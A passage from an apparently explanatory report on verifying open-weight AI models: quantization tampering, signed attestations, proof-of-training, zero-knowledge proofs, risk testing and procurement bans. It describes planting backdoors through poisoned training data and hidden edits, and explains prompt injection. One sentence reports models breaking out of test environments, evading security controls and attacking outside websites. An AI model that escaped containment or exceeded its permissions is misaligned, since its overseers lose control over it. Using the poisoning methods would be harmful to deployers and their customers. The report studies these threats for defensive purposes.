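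These small differences matter because an attacker can hide edits among them. In a model of 1.5 billion parameters, about two million small random edits looked no different from the normal variation between machines. In another test, Liu and Tsai altered the entry for a single word so that the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and the altered model still passed all their statistical checks. If all unaltered copies are identical, any edit can be detected because it changes the hash. In their main experiment, one compiler setting made the copies identical across all machines for every format, with no measurable loss of quality, but llama.cpp's maintainers had not made it the default by September 2026.

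Liu and Tsai propose that the quantizer sign a list of all its inputs, and that independent rebuilders repeat the work and post the results in a transparency log. Most users could then rely on those results instead of repeating the work themselves. But the scheme covers only the quantization. An attacker can prepare a full-precision model that behaves normally until someone quantizes it, and an honest rebuilder would reproduce the harmful copy exactly.

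### Signed claims about the training

An attestation is a signed statement that a given process produced a given file. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a scheme in which the developer records the versions of its datasets, code and software, the main training settings, the type of hardware and a hash of the training logs. The developer signs this record together with the hash of the finished model, so nobody can attach the record to a different file. Before the model enters the customer's systems, the customer's software checks the record and an AI bill of materials. It then admits the model, blocks it or quarantines it until a person has looked at it. The paper reports no results.

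Such a signature is useful if the claims later turn out to be false, because the developer can't deny having made them. But it doesn't make the claims true, since a developer that trained on pirated books can leave them out of the record and sign it anyway.

With secure hardware, the customer relies on the chip maker instead of the developer. In the procedure Zingg and colleagues describe, the training program runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that shields the program from the machine's owner. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of its code and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The program then adds hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. A user compares the resulting report with the published code, data and weights. If the developer has changed any of them, the hashes don't match.

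This is a much better guarantee than the developer's own signature, but only if the manufacturer is honest and nobody has found a way to break into the protected environment. The public can make the full comparison only for models whose data and code are public. Zingg and colleagues add that researchers have demonstrated the method only for small models and for fine-tuning, although newer graphics processors with protected environments may soon relax that limit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a handful of companies own the designs, and states that don't trust those companies are unlikely to base a treaty on their chips. They estimate that new chips made specially for verification would take six to ten years.

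Even perfect hardware would attest to a training run on poisoned data. Suppose an attacker posts documents on websites that a developer later crawls, and training on them makes the model write insecure code whenever a certain company's name appears. The developer hashes the dataset with these documents in it, and the hardware correctly confirms that the declared program processed this dataset and produced these weights. The signatures are valid and the claims are true, but the model has a backdoor. A malicious developer could plant the documents itself and get the same valid attestation. Tan and colleagues accept that integrity checks cannot rule out backdoors, and they recommend limiting what any admitted model can do, for example by restricting its access to files and the internet.

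### Re-running part of the training

A verifier who doesn't want to rely on a chip maker can repeat some of the training. Jia and colleagues proposed this in 2021 and called it proof-of-learning. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records the data and settings used between them. The verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints, repeats the training from the start of each and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud later proposed proof-of-training-data, which focuses on the claim that the developer used a particular dataset and nothing else. The developer commits to the data and its order, for instance by publishing a hash, and the verifier checks the saved checkpoints against that commitment.

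An attacker can influence a model just by choosing which documents it is trained on and in what order. Zingg and colleagues suggest that a developer could first publish a hash of its whole data collection and then let a public source of random numbers determine the selection and order. A developer that wanted to plant a backdoor would then probably have to add more poisoned documents, which would make them easier to find.

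Re-running everything would cost as much as the original training, so the verifier takes a sample. Suppose the developer divides a run into 100 segments, and the verifier re-runs 20 of them, chosen at random after the developer has handed over the record. If one segment is false, the verifier catches it with a probability of 20%. If five are false, the probability that all five fall among the 80 unchecked segments is

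(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32,

so the verifier catches at least one of them with a probability of about 68%. To raise this to 95%, the verifier would have to re-run 45 segments. Against a single false segment, a 95% chance requires 95 of the 100.

Liu and Tsai apply the same calculation to partial checks of quantized files. If *m* of *N* units are false, the number a verifier must check for a given level of confidence grows roughly in proportion to *N*/*m*. Spot checks therefore work well against a developer that invented half its record but badly against one that changed a single segment, which can easily hold the few poisoned documents a backdoor may need.

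The comparison is also imprecise because repeated training usually gives slightly different weights. The verifier therefore has to accept a near match, and a dishonest developer can try to keep its changes within the permitted difference. Zingg and colleagues call proof-of-learning fragile. Gensyn, a company developing a competing method, says both techniques are efficient but lack strong security guarantees.

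### Zero-knowledge proofs

A verifier who repeats the training has to see the data and the weights, which many developers will not allow. A zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic certificate that a computation was correct, would remove this obstacle because it does not reveal the computation's secret inputs. The developer would publish commitments (in effect, hashes) to its dataset and its model, and then prove that the declared training procedure produces that model from that dataset. Checking such a proof takes much less work than repeating the training.

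Producing the proof takes an enormous amount of computation, because it has to cover the prediction, the error calculation and the weight update in every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a fairly simple image classifier.

The largest model in the survey by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues has 13 billion parameters, and a system called VeriLoRA took about 250 seconds to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning on it. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take 29 days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds per step for a LoRA adapter of rank 8, or about 47 hours for 10,000 steps. A laptop can check the combined proof for all 10,000 steps in 0.13 seconds. Proofs of this kind are therefore becoming practical for a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model,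 but they would cover only the company's own fine-tuning.

For large base models, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an estimate that proving the training with existing methods would multiply its cost by about 500,000. If that were all computing time, a run that took one day would occupy the same machines for almost 1,400 years. They also point out that existing proofs require exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas graphics processors constantly round their results. The developer therefore has to convert the model to a simpler number format first, so the proof applies to an approximation of the training rather than the calculations the processors made.

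Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose their own design to avoid both problems. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and the architecture. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while independent devices record the traffic between its machines. An auditor later picks some steps, and the developer must prove only those. The researchers estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, not counting the proofs themselves, and that a working prototype is about three years away. Nobody has yet tested the system as a whole, so these figures are projections. The design also does not cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their weights for each token), though both are common among the most capable systems. And since the auditor checks only a sample,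 a single false step could easily go undetected, as in the example of the 100 segments.

To avoid the computation needed to prove how a model was trained, Liang and colleagues prove how well it performs. The developer commits to the finished weights before seeing the auditor's test texts, so it cannot adapt the model to them. It then proves how well the committed model performs on those texts. For a model of 13 billion parameters, the operations that the prototype covers took 131 seconds to prove. This is a good way to check a claim about the quality of a secret model, but the proof would be equally valid if the developer had trained the model on stolen or poisoned data.

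### OPEN-1B and bit-for-bit replay

Re-running a training step would be a much stronger check if honest re-runs always gave exactly the same result. Ordinary training software doesn't guarantee this, because computers round the result of almost every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds the sum back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers at once, and different types of processor add them in different orders. The small differences build up over many training steps.

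In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh repeated training runs exactly on three types of Nvidia processor. Their largest model was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues did the same for a model with 1.61 billion parameters, across Nvidia and Apple graphics processors and ordinary computer processors. They work at Gensyn, which released the model in September 2026 and has a commercial interest in verifiable training.

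The OPEN-1B release includes the final weights, the full pretraining dataset, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, the training code, a hash for every step and a program for auditors. The model was trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. Gensyn's software library, RepOps, makes every machine add numbers in the same order and avoids the merged multiplication and addition that caused trouble in the quantized files. It also treats extremely small numbers as zero, because Apple's graphics processors do so. The order of the training data depends only on a published starting number and the list of data files, so it stays the same however many machines are used.

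An auditor who wants to check a step does the following:

1. The auditor downloads the data and the last published checkpoint before that step.
2. The audit program reconstructs the batch of text for the step in its original order. For most of the run, a batch had 1,152 passages of 4,096 tokens each.
3. The program works through the share of each of the 48 original processors, one after another, and adds up the results in the order in which the cluster added them.
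4. It updates the weights and compares the hash of the result with the published hash. If a single bit differs, the step fails.

Because the checkpoints are 100 steps apart, an auditor who picks a step in between presumably has to replay all the steps since the previous checkpoint.

Donaghy and colleagues don't report how long an audit takes, but their training speed implies about 15 minutes per step on one H100, the data-centre processor they used, and about 2.4 years for the whole run. An ordinary laptop would need far longer. They therefore want many volunteers to check different steps until the whole run is covered. If a thousand people each checked a different random step, they would cover 1.2% of the run and have a 1.2% chance of catching a single false step. Checking every step would make catching it nearly certain, but the team doesn't say how many steps outsiders have checked so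 far. The team got some confirmation during training, when it had to restart the run several times from a saved checkpoint and compared the hashes of the repeated steps.

Exact replay made the training much slower. The team measured the speed of the same model on the same 48 processors with different software:

| Software | Tokens per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch, 16-bit | 1,136,000 | none |
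| RepOps, 8-bit, without hashing | 217,500 | 5.2 times |
| RepOps, 8-bit, with a hash at every step (as in the released run) | 169,400 | 6.7 times |
| RepOps, 16-bit, without hashing | 129,100 | 8.8 times |

Donaghy and colleagues put the cost increase at about fivefold, excluding hashing. They expect to eliminate most of the hashing time by moving that work to the graphics processors. To keep the run affordable, they also had to use 8-bit arithmetic, which made the model's predictions slightly worse. The cost also limited how much they could train the model. OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size from Ai2, was trained on ten times as many tokens and averages 31.9 on a set of standard tests, compared with 25.4 for OPEN-1B.

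Much of the overhead seems to come from allowing strangers to use different hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making training exactly repeatable on identical machines slows it by only 1.6 to 8.2% for a seven-billion-parameter model. A regulator with the same processors as the developer could therefore check a run with much less overhead than Gensyn's volunteers can, but the public would then have to trust the regulator.

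The OPEN-1B method has other limits. RepOps is proprietary, so auditors depend on Gensyn's software to check Gensyn's model unless someone writes an independent version. The audit also covers only pretraining, so if a company fine-tunes OPEN-1B into a customer-service assistant with ordinary software, nobody can replay the fine-tuning. Zingg and colleagues consider the approach effective for models of about a billion parameters but not yet efficient enough for the largest ones.

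### An accurate record of bad data

If volunteers replay every training step of OPEN-1B and all the hashes match, they know exactly which data went into the model, but not whether the data was any good. About two-thirds of it came from DCLM-Baseline, a public collection of web pages, and the rest from three other public collections. Donaghy and colleagues relied on the filters the collections' makers had applied and added only a few simple rules of their own, such as a size limit for code files. If a planted document got past the original filters, it probably went into the training, and every audit would confirm that it was part of the training data.

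Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases, but claim that it makes backdoors planted with undisclosed data detectable. This seems right for a fully audited run. But auditing gives an attacker a reason to hide the poison in the disclosed data, where Zingg and colleagues argue it is very hard to find. Proof of training therefore protects buyers from developers who lie about their data, but does little against poison in data that the developer has honestly disclosed.

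Supporters can reply that the record becomes useful when someone later finds a fault by other means, such as tests that don't need the developer's help. In the LAION-5B case, nobody could list all the image generators built on the dataset. OPEN-1B's record would allow a much more precise search. If researchers found a poisoned page in DCLM-Baseline, they could work out whether the page was used in training (the run used only about 89% of each collection) and, if so, at which step, then compare the checkpoints from before and after that step. They might still not learn who was responsible because, as Zingg and colleagues note, a third party could have planted the page before the developer collected it.

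This is a good argument for keeping exact records of base models, even if nobody can yet judge all the data in them. It is weaker for the models that most firms use. To warn the appliance firm from the earlier example, someone would have to follow the record from the base model through the fine-tune to the quantized copy. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that existing attestation formats cannot represent a model with several parent models from different organisations. Quantization should be the easiest of these steps to document, since it involves no training and takes few inputs, but none of the 198 popular repositories in Liu and Tsai's census had documented it fully.

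## The case for testing the model and guarding the application

A firm that needs a model now cannot wait until someone supplies the missing records. Many security engineers and AI vendors therefore advise deployers to judge a model by how it behaves in the application they are building, and to design the application so that a bad answer does little damage. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, told an audience in Lisbon that a business has to make sure its own system is secure, whether the model inside it is open or closed, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

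Complete records would not change this advice much, because clean data does not guarantee good behaviour. A model trained only on lawful, unpoisoned text can still invent a refund policy. It can also be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the application reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its owner. The attack happens after training, so a list of training sources is little help in predicting how well a model will resist it. The security writer ekr (2026) notes that models can misbehave even when nobody is attacking them, and that nobody yet knows how to eliminate this risk.

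### From the use to a list of risks

The deployer starts by describing the use, because the same fault can be serious in one application and harmless in another. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) gives the example of hallucination, a model's tendency to make up facts, which matters a great deal if the model summarises search results and perhaps not at all if it suggests story ideas. The appliance firm from the earlier example would write down who will talk to its assistant, what the assistant can look up or change, and which mistakes would hurt someone or cost money.

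It then needs a list of things that could go wrong. In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published a white paper for companies that run open-weight models themselves. Microsoft announced it under the heading "Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments". According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the two companies sort the risks into five categories and 30 narrower types. They argue that the risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, not on open weights alone. The taxonomy is on GitHub, where anyone can propose changes.

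The table lists some of the risk types, with invented examples for the appliance firm. The last column refers to the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a public ranking of models that uses the same taxonomy.

| Category | Some of the risk types | What could happen at the appliance firm | In the first Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Help with cyberattacks, malicious tool calls | A hidden instruction makes the assistant cancel orders | Help with cyberattacks only |
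| Data protection | Disclosure of personal or training data, model theft | A customer obtains someone else's address | No |
| Content | Self-harm, child safety, weapons of mass destruction, sexual images made without consent | A distressed customer gets dangerous advice | The first three |
| Human–AI interaction | Deception, manipulative design, flattery | The assistant pressures a customer to buy an extended warranty | No |
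| Bias | Profiling, marginalisation | Customers who write poor English get worse help | No |

IBM sells software that turns this step into three questionnaires. Cassagnol and Hind describe them in *IBM enhances the capabilities of watsonx.governance*. The first covers the risks of the use, the second the risks of the model, and the third the risks that arise only when the two are combined, such as a licence that forbids the planned use. The model risks include "uncertain data provenance". A missing data record is thus one risk to weigh against others, and a firm might accept it for an assistant that answers questions about spare parts but not for one that screens job applicants.

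### Testing the whole application

The firm then tests for the risks on its list. Microsoft's *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry* recommends testing a model as part of the complete system, since a model can behave differently once it has the firm's instructions and documents. The appliance firm could take a few hundred real questions from its old emails, have its repair staff write down the correct answers, and compare them with the assistant's. It should include harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill the mould in a washing machine, because a useful assistant must answer them. It should also test long conversations, because *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), an analysis of open-weight models, identifies attacks spread over several messages as a weakness that companies need to address.

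If the assistant makes a serious error in 1% of its answers, the probability that it gets through 300 random questions without one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A firm that sees no serious errors in 300 questions can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But if customers ask 10,000 questions a month, a rate just below 1% still means almost 100 serious errors a month. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 questions without a serious error. These calculations assume that customers will ask the same kinds of questions as the test contains, which an attacker won't do. The test will also miss a backdoor unless one of its questions happens to contain the trigger.

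### Safeguards around the model

Since testing will miss some faults, the firm also limits what the assistant can reach. Suppose the order system gives the assistant only the orders of the customer who has logged in. A successful prompt injection then cannot extract anyone else's address from that system, because ordinary software enforces the limit whatever the model writes. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* lists identity checks, permissions and logs among the things safety depends on, alongside guardrails and evaluation. NSS Labs (2026), which tests security products, likewise tells companies to manage how much authority they delegate to AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. Limiting access is probably the most reliable safeguard for a deployer that knows little about its model, because it does not depend on the model behaving well.

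Filters are less reliable, but they can catch problems that permissions don't address. An input filter checks what the customer types and what the application retrieves, and an output filter checks the answer before the customer sees it. The appliance firm could block any answer that contains a discount code or tells customers to open a gas valve. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend both kinds, along with human oversight and limits on how many requests a user can send. One reason they give is that a firm can change a filter as soon as it learns of a new attack, whereas it may have to wait much longer for a retrained model.

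Once the assistant is in use, the firm monitors its conversations and follows news about the model. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to watch for new variants of the model, changes to the repositories that distribute it, new ways of misusing it and newly reported vulnerabilities. The firm can tell whether this news affects its assistant only if it knows the model's lineage, so even a firm that relies on testing needs a record of it.

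The last step is to repeat the tests after every change. With a hosted model, that includes every update by the provider. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, an opinion piece in favour of open weights, concedes that even a downloaded model's results can be affected by quantization, the software that runs the model, the instructions and the generation settings. The appliance firm should therefore test the assistant again if it switches from a 4-bit copy to a 3-bit copy to save memory, even though the model's name hasn't changed.

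### Origin before behaviour

Microsoft and NVIDIA reject the purest form of this view, in which a file's origin would not matter as long as the application passed its tests. They tell companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means checking the file's signature before testing the model. They argue that testing can establish only how a file behaves, not what it is. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk.

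One reason to check a model file's origin is that someone may have weakened the model's safeguards before a company downloaded it, and a company that tests only whether the model does its job may not notice. A company that knows the file's origin also knows which published test results and vulnerability reports apply to it. Checking the origin is sensible because a signature takes seconds to check and covers the whole file, whereas a test covers only the inputs that someone thought to try.

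However, the two companies use "provenance" here to mean only file integrity, and the advice is hard to follow for a quantized copy like the appliance firm's, because the original developer's signature does not cover it. The firm could download the small company's fine-tuned model at full precision, check its signature if it has one, and quantize it on its own machine. Otherwise it has to accept an unresolved risk and rely more heavily on permissions and filters.

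### Model Risk Bench

NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for measuring and reducing the risks of AI models, on 1 December 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, NVIDIA developed it with Microsoft and members of the Open Secure AI Alliance. NVIDIA formed the alliance in July 2026 with Microsoft, IBM, Adobe, SpaceX and more than 30 other companies to develop open tools for AI safety and cybersecurity. The Linux Foundation has overseen the alliance since September. Shivam reports in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that Google and OpenAI did not join, though both had supported an open letter against blanket restrictions on open-weight models.

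Model Risk Bench combines shared definitions of risks with tests and methods for further training. It is meant to let a developer or deployer measure a weakness, train the model to reduce it and measure again. Gray Swan (2026), a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, developed 12 of the benchmarks with NVIDIA. They cover all five risk categories in the taxonomy, including data protection and bias. ITHome's *助力 AI 管控* adds that Cisco contributed tools, including ones for detecting personal information and tracing a model's origin.

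In October, the security company Alice reported an example of this cycle, in which further training made an NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 41 points more resistant to prompt injection. Alice supplied the training environments and used them to measure the improvement, so someone else needs to confirm the result. Still, it suggests that a deployer with enough money can repair some weaknesses without knowing what caused them.

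### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The Safety Index, run by Artificial Analysis, an independent company that compares AI models, appeared on the same day. It measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which uses common tricks to get around refusals. For *FORTRESS* (2025), one of the public tests, human experts wrote harmful requests on subjects such as explosives, terrorism and fraud, and paired each with a harmless one.

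A model's score is an average of its refusal rate on harmful requests and its answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. If the score were an arithmetic mean that counted refusals double (an invented weighting), a model that refused everything would score 67, compared with 50 under equal weights. A model that handled 90% of both kinds correctly would score 90 under either weighting.

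The index leaves out most of what would worry the appliance firm. Artificial Analysis began with harms that almost everyone condemns and postponed areas where the right answer depends on judgement or context, such as bias, manipulation and data privacy. A high score shows that a model usually refuses to help with weapons or cyberattacks, but not whether it gives correct repair instructions or keeps addresses private.

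Artificial Analysis also tests closed and open-weight models differently. It accesses closed models through their developers' own services, where the provider's filters can contribute to the result, but runs open-weight models locally without any safety filters. This understates how safe a well-built application using an open-weight model can be. But it is the right comparison for a firm about to download a model, because it shows how much protection the firm would have to add.

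### NVIDIA as test-maker and model-maker

NVIDIA has an interest in how people measure the safety of open-weight models, because it releases them. It announced Model Risk Bench in the same press release as its next family of models, Nemotron 4. Infosecurity Magazine reports that NVIDIA is expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Several other model developers, including Microsoft, AI21 and Nous Research, supported the taxonomy, and Artificial Analysis chose its first set of harms from those that industry partners had named as most worrying. So companies whose models will be compared had a say in what the comparison covers.

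So far there is little sign that this has protected NVIDIA's models. Gray Swan, an NVIDIA partner, launched its own public comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, on the same day as Model Risk Bench, and says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on prompt injection. Attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Subtler influence, such as leaving out a test that most of the partners' models would fail, would be much harder for outsiders to notice. Since the taxonomy and tools are public, other people can at least look for gaps and propose additions.

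The same figures strongly support testing models before choosing one. Two models that answer a customer's questions equally well may differ enormously in how easily a stranger can take control of them, and no summary of their training data would show this difference.

### What a small deployer can afford

Most firms don't have staff who can do all this. LatticeFlow AI, which sells risk assessments, says that companies can need months to hire specialists, choose tools and define their requirements, and that a one-off assessment soon goes out of date because models and data change. Help Net Security's *LatticeFlow AI offers managed risk assessments for enterprise AI systems* (2026) describes the company's service, which keeps testing the customer's systems and reports the results. LatticeFlow profits if customers believe the work is difficult, but AI systems do need retesting.

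Supporters can reply that some of the money open-weight models save could pay for testing. Cybernews reports that the online bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. This argument is stronger for Revolut than for the appliance firm, because savings grow with the number of users while much of the cost of a decent test stays the same.

Free test suites and public rankings help small firms more. The appliance firm can use them to rule out the worst models without running any tests itself, provided someone has tested the derived model it wants and not just the original release. It can also reduce the testing it needs by giving the assistant less to do. An assistant that only quotes from the firm's manuals and cannot see customer records has far fewer ways to cause harm.

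### Who supplies the controls

Another objection is that this approach leaves the deployer to handle the risk alone. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, warns that a firm that runs its own model may lack a provider's technical safeguards and an indemnity, which is a promise to cover certain legal losses. It recommends that companies review the model's output, document their checks and decide in advance how to handle liability. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", though Anthropic sells competing closed models.

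Gilbert replies that all advanced models have weaknesses, and that people can fix the ones they can see. But the appliance firm can't fix them, so someone else would have to. Renting an open-weight model from a cloud company is more practical. Microsoft says it investigates the security of key models before hosting them in its catalogue and keeps watching for changes afterwards. The firm would get some outside help, but it would have to send its customers' questions to another company, which it wanted to avoid.

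Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, argues that a firm hosting a model itself wants to know that the model behaves reasonably well by default. Public tests can provide some of that assurance, and strict permissions reduce the need for it. ekr doubts that a deployer can avoid trusting the developer, because a model trained by an untrusted party may behave maliciously even on the deployer's own machines. He therefore considers it critical that trusted developers offer both hosted and open-weight models.

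## The case for excluding models by developer or country

People who want to exclude models by developer or country point out that neither published data nor testing can rule out a planted backdoor, so a deployer has to trust some developer. It can choose which one, because it can usually find out who made a model. It can then judge what that developer would gain from a hidden fault and which government could order the developer to plant one.

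This argument depends heavily on the quality of the tests. Suppose a buyer thinks a model contains a backdoor with probability *p*, and its tests would find the backdoor with probability *d*. If the tests find nothing, the probability falls to *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*). With *p* at 2% and *d* at 5% (both invented), it falls only to 1.9%. With *d* at 95%, it would fall to 0.1%. When tests rarely find backdoors, the buyer's final estimate stays close to its first, which rests mainly on its opinion of the developer.

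The argument is strongest for armies and intelligence agencies. A rival state would gain far more from sabotaging their software than from sabotaging a shop's, and they can pay extra for a model they trust. Location also matters for hosted models, because customers send their questions to the provider's servers, and the provider's government may be able to demand them. Exclusion is also easy to apply, since a procurement officer can check a company's name against a list without knowing anything about AI.

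### Two bans on DeepSeek

US Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the annual defence policy law, contains two bans on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The ban for intelligence agencies, listed in the online archive AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from national security systems, including those that contractors run. The standards must include exceptions for research and national security purposes. Because the section refers to an application or service, it is unclear whether it covers DeepSeek's weights on an agency's own server.

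The Defense Department's ban, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, covers any AI that DeepSeek developed. It also covers AI from High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, and from companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%. The department had 30 days to remove such AI from its systems, and contractors may not use it to perform a defence contract. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers case by case, such as for research or testing. The law firm Freshfields warns in *AI Supply Chain and Security* that even subcontractors should expect to certify compliance. A false certificate could violate the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that cheat the government.

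Section 1532 requires the Secretary only to consider a broader ban, which would exclude AI from other companies that he judges a risk to national security. A company can qualify if it is based in a "covered nation" such as China, is controlled by one, or appears on certain government lists. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the section as prohibiting systems from covered nations in general, but under the statute that prohibition depends on the Secretary's guidance.

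On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, according to CISTEC's *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026). Being on that list is one way to qualify under section 1532, but the addition changed little because companies based in China qualify anyway. A ban on Alibaba's Qwen models would still need the Secretary's decision. Two weeks after the listing, China's finance ministry barred the Chinese government from buying products made by 46 American companies, including defence firms. Excluding models by country may therefore prompt similar exclusions in return.

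### The draft clause on American AI

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many federal agencies, proposed a much broader rule in March 2026. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would limit contractors to AI systems "developed and produced in the United States" and prohibit any AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". The draft doesn't define a component, so a parent model, an adapter or perhaps even a synthetic dataset might count.

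The contractor would also be responsible for its AI provider's compliance. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to vouch for its AI provider, even though their only agreement is a standard online one that the company cannot negotiate. It might also lack the facts it needs to vouch for the provider. GSA's list of documents that agencies can request includes test methods and known biases but does not mention training data or parent models.

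The draft would exclude the Swiss model Apertus, whose developers publish their training data, and admit an American model whose data nobody outside the company has seen. This is an odd choice for a security measure, and a preference for domestic industry explains it better than fear of sabotage.

GSA has postponed the clause, leaving it out of the next update of its standard contract terms and extending the comment period to 3 April, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). A later update is supposed to include the final version.

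### What tests of Chinese models can and cannot show

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has compared Chinese AI models with American ones. According to the National Law Review, CAISI judged in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models. In July it found GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, about as capable overall as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about six months older. CAISI said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

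These findings concern capability, so they are not evidence for or against a planted fault. They do help to estimate how much a buyer gives up by excluding Chinese models. A buyer that rents its models gives up little, since the best closed American models are ahead. But a buyer that wants to run the model on its own servers, like the appliance firm, would have had to forgo what was probably the strongest model available.

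Models from different countries have behaved badly. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute but did not try to breach other companies' websites. They add that models from Anthropic and OpenAI evaded security controls and did attack outside websites in the summer of 2026. Test results can also differ widely between models from the same country. In Gray Swan's prompt injection tests, for example, NVIDIA's model did far worse than Google's.

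A result like NVIDIA's is a good reason to reject a particular model, but it is weak evidence of the developer's intentions. A model may obey an attacker because its developer spent too little on safety training, and a competent saboteur would make sure the model did well on public tests. A purchasing ban also would not protect organisations from third parties who misuse a model. Ding and Anderson mention a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Those organisations were in danger whether or not they used DeepSeek themselves.

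### Opposition to blanket bans

The American government has considered measures that would affect private firms too. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List. American companies would then have needed a licence to use their models. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open-weight models.

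The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Google and OpenAI supported, appeared the same month and opposed blanket restrictions. NVIDIA and Anthropic also oppose blanket bans and want regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because users pay only for the computing power to run them. He would instead restrict exports of advanced chips, prevent large-scale distillation of American models, and require safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed.

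Both companies have commercial interests here. Amodei's proposals on chips and distillation would slow down Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and NVIDIA builds some of its own models on Chinese ones. Their argument is still a good one against a general ban, which would deprive a shop of a cheap model to prevent sabotage that few people would attempt against a shop. It does not refute the narrower rule in section 1532, because a defence ministry faces a different threat and can decide what it buys without telling anyone else what to use.

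However, a government can exclude a developer for reasons unrelated to the developer's country. In February 2026 the US president ordered federal agencies to stop using technology from Anthropic, an American company, and the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk. According to the National Law Review, a court blocked parts of these measures a month later. A deployer that treats government exclusion lists as technical advice may therefore avoid a model for political reasons.

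### Ancestry as a graph

The strongest objection is that a country label often describes only the last company to work on a model. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah et al., 2026) argues that a graph represents a model's origins better than a single label. The graph would include base weights, merged models, datasets, and the models that generated training examples or judged answers, and these can come from several countries.

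According to NVIDIA's own documentation, 27 of 46 models examined in its Nemotron family started from the weights of the Chinese model Qwen, nine from Meta's Llama, and only ten from weights NVIDIA had trained itself. A buyer who chose Nemotron to avoid Chinese models and picked at random from these 46 would have had a better than even chance of getting one built on Qwen.

Chang and Shah, who work for Cisco and VAIL, used their companies' model-tracing tools to test whether the documented ancestry was still detectable. Cisco's tool compares weights, and VAIL's compares the scores that models give to possible next tokens when they process the same text. For each Nemotron model, they looked up the most similar models in each company's catalogue (15 in Cisco's, 100 in VAIL's) and counted how many were Qwen models.

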